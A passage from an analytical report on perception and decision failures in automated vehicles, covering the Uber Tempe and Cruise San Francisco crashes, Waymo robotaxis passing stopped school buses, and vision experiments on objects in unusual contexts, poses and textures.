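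The forecast 1.5 seconds before impact was especially harmful. The software treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

Even if the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path correctly. It assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their measured speed, and only if it kept labelling them "pedestrian". In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the absence of a crossing. In its later analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians away from a crossing but would not assign them the goal of crossing there. The later explanation fits the rest of the design better.

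Uber ATG had plenty of evidence against that assumption. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing the road where there was no crossing, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs beside it told people not to cross.

### One second without braking

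The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, did not brake for one second. Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the one-second delay, called action suppression, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. Uber ATG had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

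After the delay, the software braked up to its limits if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The limits also meant that the software had to recognise a hazard early. Braking that builds at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. A car travelling at 44.8 mph would need about 42 metres to stop this way, compared with 29 metres if full braking began at once. To stop short of Herzberg, the software would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, without the delay, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph under the same limits.

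The Volvo had its own factory-fitted automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. This was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system might therefore have saved Herzberg's life.

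### The operator and the company

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator, who failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. A television programme was streaming on her account. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

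The NTSB listed three failings at Uber ATG as contributing causes: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber ATG had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

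The software's poor recognition of pedestrians was one of several failures. Uber ATG knew its system was unfinished and relied on a person to catch the mistakes, but it gave that person a monotonous job with no partner and almost no supervision.

Uber ATG stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber ATG had removed the one-second delay, and the software braked even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Braking could also build up four times as fast. In the same emergency 1.2 seconds from impact, that would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, each car again carried two people, and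 a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

When Uber ATG simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers had revised the software knowing exactly how the crash happened.

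### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise robotaxi moved off from a traffic light at Market and 5th Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan driven by a person was in the lane to its left. A woman was crossing the road ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

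The main technical account of the San Francisco collision is a root cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise commissioned it and filed it with a California regulator, together with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis has long redactions. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Findings that count against the robotaxi are therefore more reliable than those that excuse it.

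The times in the table are in seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time | The woman | The robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Walks near the junction | Starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | Steps into the road | Predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Is on a collision course with the Nissan | Forecasts both paths but does not consider that they might collide |
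| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −2.0 | Is on the Nissan's bonnet or roof | Loses track of her, then recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | Lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.3 | Lies in the road | Classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | Lies in the road | Sends commands to brake and steer right |
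| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| +1.78 | Is under the car | Comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | Is under the car | Moves off to pull over |
| +5.8 | Is under the car | Detects a wheel problem and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | Is under the car | Stops for good |

The software labelled the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds. Its first important omission, before anyone was hurt, was that it did not consider that she and the Nissan might hit each other. It compared the forecasts for both with its own planned path, but not with one another. It also did not treat the Nissan's impact with her as a reason to slow down.

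The robotaxi braked late, in response to "occupied space" in front of it rather than to a pedestrian it was still tracking. The ability to brake for unidentified obstacles was a sensible precaution, but the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit the woman.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the car might not have either, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] had reacted" to the Nissan's collision. The first conclusion is plausible, because only 2.9 seconds separated the two impacts, and Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake. The second is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had called for braking 0.78 seconds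 before impact. If it had started to brake when the Nissan hit her, it would have had about two more seconds. Koopman therefore argues that the robotaxi could physically have stopped in time.

Cruise staff called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked her. In a similar collision since then, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The report suggests that developers should plan for another vehicle throwing a person into their car's path, though it is not evidence that the Waymo made a mistake.

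### Why the robotaxi pulled over

The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on where the impact had occurred. The car was meant to stay where it was after a serious frontal collision, but after a milder one, such as some side impacts, it could pull over to the side of the road to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

The software located an impact by checking where it had been tracking objects just before. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could barely detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where that manoeuvre was supposed to end, but a labelling error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place. As a result, the software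 rejected the spot where the car had stopped, and the car moved on after about a twentieth of a second.

After a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible vulnerable road user, so it was already allowing for a person. According to Exponent, the software's intermittent classification of the woman therefore played no part in the decision to pull over. The decision was affected by the software's error about her position.

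The software did not correct the mistake as the car moved. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, so the left wheels turned at a different speed from the others. The software, which still had no representation of a person under the car, treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

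Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road so quickly.

### Keeping track of a person out of view

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes two ways the car's software failed to retain information. It lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and it then started to pull over without accounting for having run over someone. Exponent acknowledges that a human driver who felt the bump would have stopped to investigate. The driver would have known that the woman must still be nearby, even without seeing her.

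Software can approximate this reasoning, which depends on the object permanence described earlier. Suppose it last located a person at $x_0$ at time $t_0$, and assumes that the person has moved no faster than $v$ since. At time $t$, the person must be somewhere in

$$H(t) = \{x : |x - x_0| \le v(t - t_0)\} \setminus E(t),$$

where $E(t)$ is the area that the sensors show to be empty and the backslash means that this area is removed. In San Francisco, about 2.1 seconds passed between the last correct classification and the robotaxi's first stop. Allowing a generous 3 metres per second gives a circle about 6 metres in radius. The sensors could check much of the road inside it, but not the space under the car. A collision had just occurred, and an obstacle had been directly in front of the bumper. This would not prove that the woman was under the car, but it would make moving off indefensible.

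A practical system would use probabilities instead of a sharp boundary, and it would eventually have to delete lost tracks. People walk into shops, and sensors sometimes report objects that do not exist, so software that kept every track would soon be braking for people and objects that were not there. The system can keep tracks longer when deleting them is more dangerous. After a collision, for example, moving off too soon can kill someone, while waiting a minute for a remote operator holds up traffic.

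### What Cruise changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems, all of which had the defect. Cruise wrote new collision-detection software and said that the robotaxi would have stayed still after hitting the woman if it had been running this software. The report described no change to how the cars tracked people before an impact or responded to a collision in the next lane. *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), from the regulator NHTSA, described a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took appropriate caution around pedestrians in the road.

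Cruise estimated that the defect could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 39% if the true rate were one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one per 100 million. A single collision is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better than the lower one.

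Cruise's handling of the aftermath damaged the company at least as much as the software did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had intended to show what happened by playing a video, but a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it and nobody had then mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no evidence that Cruise had deliberately tried to mislead. Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

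### Different gaps in the concept of a pedestrian

Herzberg's movement matched none of the patterns that Uber ATG's software was designed to predict. She was on foot, pushing a bicycle across a traffic lane far from a crossing. Every category the software assigned her led it to predict her path wrongly. The woman in San Francisco fitted a familiar pattern until the Nissan hit her. Cruise's software could recognise a pedestrian and predict that she would walk across the road, but it did not represent a person as still present after the sensors lost her.

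Better recognition would probably have helped more in Tempe than in San Francisco. If Uber ATG's software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start and kept the label, it could have used several seconds of tracking history to predict that she would cross. In San Francisco, a more reliable classifier might have led to earlier braking, but after the impact the software needed to locate the woman, regardless of how it classified her.

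Neither crash is a clear example of a shortcut that a network learned from its training data. Engineers at Uber ATG decided which goals went with which categories, when to discard an object's history and how long to delay braking. The Cruise car pulled over because of a protocol that engineers had designed and an error in a map. The closest thing to a failure on unfamiliar input came when the Cruise car lost track of the woman as she tumbled over the Nissan. Few training images can have shown anyone in that position, but the public version of Exponent's report does not establish that this was the reason.

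Each company's fix was specific to its own failure. Cruise's update made its cars stay still after a collision like the one in San Francisco, which would not have helped Herzberg. Uber ATG changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed. That would have helped in San Francisco only if the software had also connected the unidentified obstacle in front of the bumper with the pedestrian it had been tracking two seconds earlier.

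## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some did so after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it.

### What a stopped school bus means

An American school bus that stops for children turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign attached to the driver's side. What other drivers must do depends on these signals and the type of road. The table summarises the rules in Texas.

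| The bus | A car behind it | A car coming the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, signals off | Follows or overtakes as usual | Carries on |
| Waiting at a traffic light, signals off | Queues as usual | Carries on |
| Stopped with red lights flashing, undivided road | Stops and waits | Stops and waits |
| Stopped with red lights flashing, divided road | Stops and waits | Carries on |

Drivers who have to wait may go once the bus moves off or turns off its signals. Other states have different exemptions for oncoming traffic, some of which depend on the number of lanes, so software that follows the Texas rules could break the law elsewhere. The car also has to notice when a stop is beginning. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about every case of a car passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload, even if its stop arm had only started to move.

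The stop arm on a school bus looks like an ordinary stop sign, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it has a different meaning. Drivers can pass an ordinary stop sign after stopping and checking that the way is clear, but they must stay stopped for a school bus's stop arm even if the way looks clear.

Cars must stop for a school bus with flashing lights because the bus hides children. A child who has just got off may walk around the front of the bus into the road, where an approaching driver can't see them until the last moment. Object permanence would not be enough to protect this child, because the car may never have detected them. The software has to treat the flashing lights as evidence of people its sensors have not found. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to drivers illegally passing school buses, and almost half of those who died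 were pedestrians under 18, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026).

### From the first investigation to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

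Austin's school district had recorded many of these incidents because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district's lawyers reported 19 violations since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one violation, a Waymo passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

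Waymo's engineers identified a fault in October, and the company corrected it in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). No car had to go back to a garage, because the recall formally recorded an update that Waymo had already installed.

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that the update was in place. They are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars did not receive it until the 17th. The later violations are harder to attribute to that delay. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported a total of 24 violations by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. Austin therefore recorded 19 violations in about thirteen weeks, five in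 the next eight, which included the holidays, and roughly one in the seven after that. The decline was large but slow for a fault that Waymo had said was fixed. Waymo also made further changes that winter, so the November update may not account for all of the decline.

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether a recall solved the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential but said most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA would also investigate what caused the later incidents. The query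 could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed.

The update could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November, while about 35 weeks of school fell between the update and the query. If all the earlier incidents came from those nine weeks, and the weekly rate then fell by three quarters, about half of the total would still have come after the update. A growing fleet would raise that share. The majority does show that the problem continued after the update. It also suggests that Austin's figures do not fully represent the whole fleet, since most of the district's violations came before 17 November.

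### The remote worker's answer on 12 January 2026

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

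Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, in the lane to the Waymo's right. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo also passed the bus.

In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected too late to stop the robotaxi from pulling over. Waymo's remote worker answered while the car was still waiting lawfully, and the car broke the law only after receiving the answer. The NTSB's account includes no reason for the wrong answer. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, but allowed only a single yes or no. The three cars beside the bus may also have briefly blocked part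 of the camera's view as they drove between the bus and the Waymo.

A worker who is right nearly every time could still make this system unsafe if the software treats each answer as final. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16.$$

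A one-in-six chance of driving past a loading school bus is far too high. If the software had started at 50%, the chance after a "No" would still be 2%, well above the 0.1% threshold in the earlier braking example. The calculation assumes that the worker's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the same obstruction or glare causes both to make mistakes, the worker's answer is weaker evidence.

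A wrong "No" could kill a child, which is far worse than a wrong "Yes" holding up an empty car until somebody notices. Waymo could therefore let a single "Yes" keep the car stopped but require a second worker to confirm a "No". NHTSA had asked the company in December how its software and remote workers decided when a car could proceed past a stopped bus, so the regulator had already seen remote assistance as a possible weakness.

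### Why the cars drove on

In its recall report, Waymo explained the problem as a conflict between two rules. The company designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could move off if it calculated that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature predated the software release of 20 August 2025, but that release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and some cars then wrongly calculated that they were obstructing a priority vehicle.

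This fits the Atlanta incident, in which the Waymo had stopped near the front corner of the bus. If the software predicted that the bus was about to pull away, the car would have seemed to be in its path. Moving out of the way is right when a bus is trying to leave, but not when it is letting children off. On this explanation, the software recognised the bus well enough to stop for it but drew the wrong conclusion from the category, as when software labels a child "pedestrian" but predicts that the child will keep to the lane.

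Waymo's explanation is the best-supported account of the violations in the autumn of 2025. Although Waymo is the company responsible, it gave a specific cause, named the release that introduced the fault, and exposed a weakness in its own testing. But the explanation does not account for every violation. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations linked to the fault, at a time when Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. The fault also affected cars that had stopped or were stopping, whereas NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* described videos in which some cars did not stop at all. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, also told Ekbatani that some cars did not stop, and said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign.

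A car that never slows down may have failed to recognise the signals. These buses were upright and in plain view, unlike the overturned school buses that researchers have used to fool image classifiers, but their lights could still be hard to recognise. A flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle, so software has to combine several frames to tell a flashing light from one that is off. The pattern also varies between buses. In December, Hafezizadeh let Waymo use a car park and seven buses from different makers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, later told a Senate hearing that the company was collecting data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to The Verge. The question that the software sent to Michigan is further evidence of trouble with signals, because it would have been unnecessary if the software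 had identified them reliably. None of this proves that Waymo's cars misread the lights in any particular violation.

Other traffic may have added to the doubt. When several drivers pass a bus, its signals are usually off, and software trained on human driving could learn to infer that they are. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question on 12 January. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the passing cars caused the question. Relying on such an inference would be risky in Austin, where drivers illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year.

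Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that Waymo may be making a deeper change, from separate software modules with explicit safety rules to end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to drive largely from human examples. Koopman also thinks such a system would struggle in rare situations that have their own driving rules. Cummings's suspicion is reasonable, but the one fault that Waymo has described involved an explicit feature for priority vehicles and a new prediction method, neither of which requires an end-to-end network.

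Human error is certain in only one case. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline, since the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The sequence began with the software's uncertainty and ended with the remote worker's mistake, which released the car only because Waymo had decided that one answer was enough. For most of the other violations after the update, no cause is public.

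### Waymo's defence

Waymo declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. It told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions, and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Peña said Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and the company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

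The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses thousands of times a year, while such passes caused 61 deaths nationwide over 24 years, so we would expect 25 passes by careless human drivers to cause no collisions either. The pedestrian injury figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and encounters with school buses are a small part of that.

A fair comparison with human drivers would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. When Waymo's total stood at 19, NewsNation reported that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. Waymo accounted for about 0.28% of violations. If its cars made up more than 0.28% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, or about one in 350, they did better than the average driver. If they made up one in 3,500, they did ten times worse, which is Koopman's rough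 estimate. Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses a week across the country, but the comparison can't be made without a figure for Austin.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, was more concerned about repeated violations. Human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, he told The Texas Tribune, but "the Waymos were not learning". The cars share their software, so a fault in it can recur in any of them until Waymo corrects it. Still, treating the fleet as one driver is harsh, since it meets far more school buses than a single person would.

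Waymo could also argue that taking its cars off the road would put more people into human-driven cars, which injure pedestrians more often. The district's proposed hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, would have removed more than eight hours of service a day. Cummings described the lost service as 45 minutes at each end of the school day, far less than the district had asked for. Koopman suggested measures that would have protected children without a full suspension, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

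### Whether the update repaired the concept

According to the recall report, the updated software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. This change in priority would not help a car that failed to recognise the lights, and it did not stop a car from acting on a remote worker's mistake. The update also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses, so it may have fixed more than the priority problem.

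A driver who understands why the bus has stopped does not need a separate correction for each of these cases. They expect children, so they wait when the lights are hard to see, even if other cars are passing. Waymo might get similar behavior from its software by making "stay stopped" the default near any stationary school bus and requiring strong evidence before the car moves. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly behind buses that were parked or stuck in traffic.

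To check whether an update had repaired the concept and not just the known fault, Waymo would have to vary the situation. The decision should stay the same when the bus comes from another maker or other drivers pass it, and it should change when the signals go off or a median separates the car from the bus. The December test covered different buses, but it took place in a car park with cooperative school staff, which was a poor setting for studying impatient traffic. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

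Records from the road could show how often the software still fails. If a fleet has $n$ independent encounters without a violation, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo's fleet has thousands of encounters a week and could reach that number within a school term, but someone would have to check each one. The absence of citations is a poor substitute for checking, because most places lack cameras like Austin's.

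Waymo has since reported a similar combination of faults on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, the company wrote that its cars could enter construction zones at speed. It attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both.

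## Experiments with familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

Researchers can vary one thing at a time more easily in photographs than in traffic. They take an object that a network recognises, change only its surroundings, pose or surface, and measure how far accuracy falls. A network that recognises cows by their bodies should identify a cow on a beach about as accurately as one in a pasture, while a network that relies on grass should do much worse on the beach.

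In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used the example of a cow on a beach. An online labelling service gave an Alpine scene the label "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for the beach picture included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Because a few pictures are weak evidence, they also built a large test from the images of camera traps, which are cameras that biologists leave in the wild to be triggered by heat or movement.

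### Unusual places and unusual company

Each camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer frames the pictures. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on other pictures from those sites and on pictures from nine new sites in the region.

| Share of animal pictures misclassified | Familiar sites | New sites |
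|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19% | 41% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Errors more than doubled at new sites, whether or not the pictures were cropped to the animal. Cropping removed most of the background, so the background can't be the only cause. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differed between sites. The network shrank every picture to 299 pixels square, so cropping probably also helped by making the animal fill more of the picture.

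The ability to locate an animal transferred to new sites much better than the ability to name its species. A detector scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones, and the difference shrank to about one point when it could use several frames in a row. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed combining a general animal detector with a species classifier trained on a small local sample. *Elephants and Algorithms* (2023), a review of wildlife monitoring, reports that the general detector MegaDetector transfers easily to new environments. Naming species in new regions is still a research problem, and *WildIng* (2026) tests its wildlife recognition model on the 2018 pictures.

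In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In several positions a leading object detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". With the elephant in the picture, the detector also missed a cup and a book it had found before, and it changed a chair's label to "couch".

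They then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures. At about 21% of the positions, the detector's results for the original objects changed substantially. Much of this happened because the pasted object blocked the original ones from view. When it covered none of them, the figure was only 4.5%. Neither figure measures how often the detector missed the pasted object itself.

The pasted elephant is weaker evidence about context than it first appears. Pasting leaves sharp artificial edges, which Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge may have caused the errors. Copying an object to another spot in the same photograph also caused errors, even though it introduced no unlikely combination of objects. One of their smaller tests better isolates the influence of the surroundings. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". When they blanked out everything except the cat, the label changed to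 "cat", and when they added random noise around it, the label changed to "dog".

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, brought the elephant test up to date. They first measured how typical each pair of objects is in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. If $p(a)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $a$, and $p(a,b)$ the share that contain both $a$ and $b$, the score is

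$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}.$$

This "normalized pointwise mutual information" is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for objects that appear together as often as expected by chance, and −1 for objects that never appear together. Suppose two objects each appear in 1% of photographs, so that by chance they would appear together in 0.01%. The score is about 0.74 if they actually appear together in 0.5% of photographs, and −0.2 if they appear together in only 0.001%.

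On real photographs, recent models did 5.4 to 11.0 points better when an object appeared with objects commonly found near it than with unusual ones. The models ranged from detectors trained on about 100,000 images to image-and-text models trained on about two billion. Photographs of unusual combinations might also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make 5,523 scenes in which every object was meant to be fully visible.

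Researchers trained the vision model from *DINOv3* (2025) to list the objects in a picture, and scored it out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Adding four objects that usually appear with the main one lowered its score only from 91.3 to 88.6, so clutter alone did little harm. Adding four unusual objects lowered it from 92.0 to 48.0. In a check on an earlier version of the scenes, people named the main object 98.3% of the time when it stood alone and 97.3% of the time among objects that never accompany it in COCO's training photographs, while the model fell from 98% to 67%, a gap that remains eight years after the elephant experiment.

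### Odd poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, and rendered them against a plain background. All 30 belonged to categories in ImageNet, a standard training set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The Inception-v3 classifier got 83% of the images right when the objects were shown from ordinary angles. With random angles, positions and distances, median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3%. For poses that the network classified correctly, the smallest tilt that produced a wrong label was typically about 8 degrees. The network also failed on real photographs of vehicles in unusual poses, including an overturned school bus.

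The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random distances left many objects much smaller than in an ordinary view. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without a background, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each, so guessing would score 50%.

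| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images for having fooled another network. On the rest, the best of the five vision networks still got only 82%, while people were nearly perfect. Gemini matched people even with the harder images included, so at least one family of models had closed this gap by 2024. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why. Gemini may have compared each name with the image, as people can, or its training data may have included more unusual views.

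### Texture against shape

An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both the shape of a cat and the texture of fur, so a correct label does not reveal which one a network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted how often people and networks chose the shape's category, considering only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

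People chose shape over texture 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the classifier ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks. Networks could often classify ImageNet pictures by texture. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of anything large, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet's test pictures.

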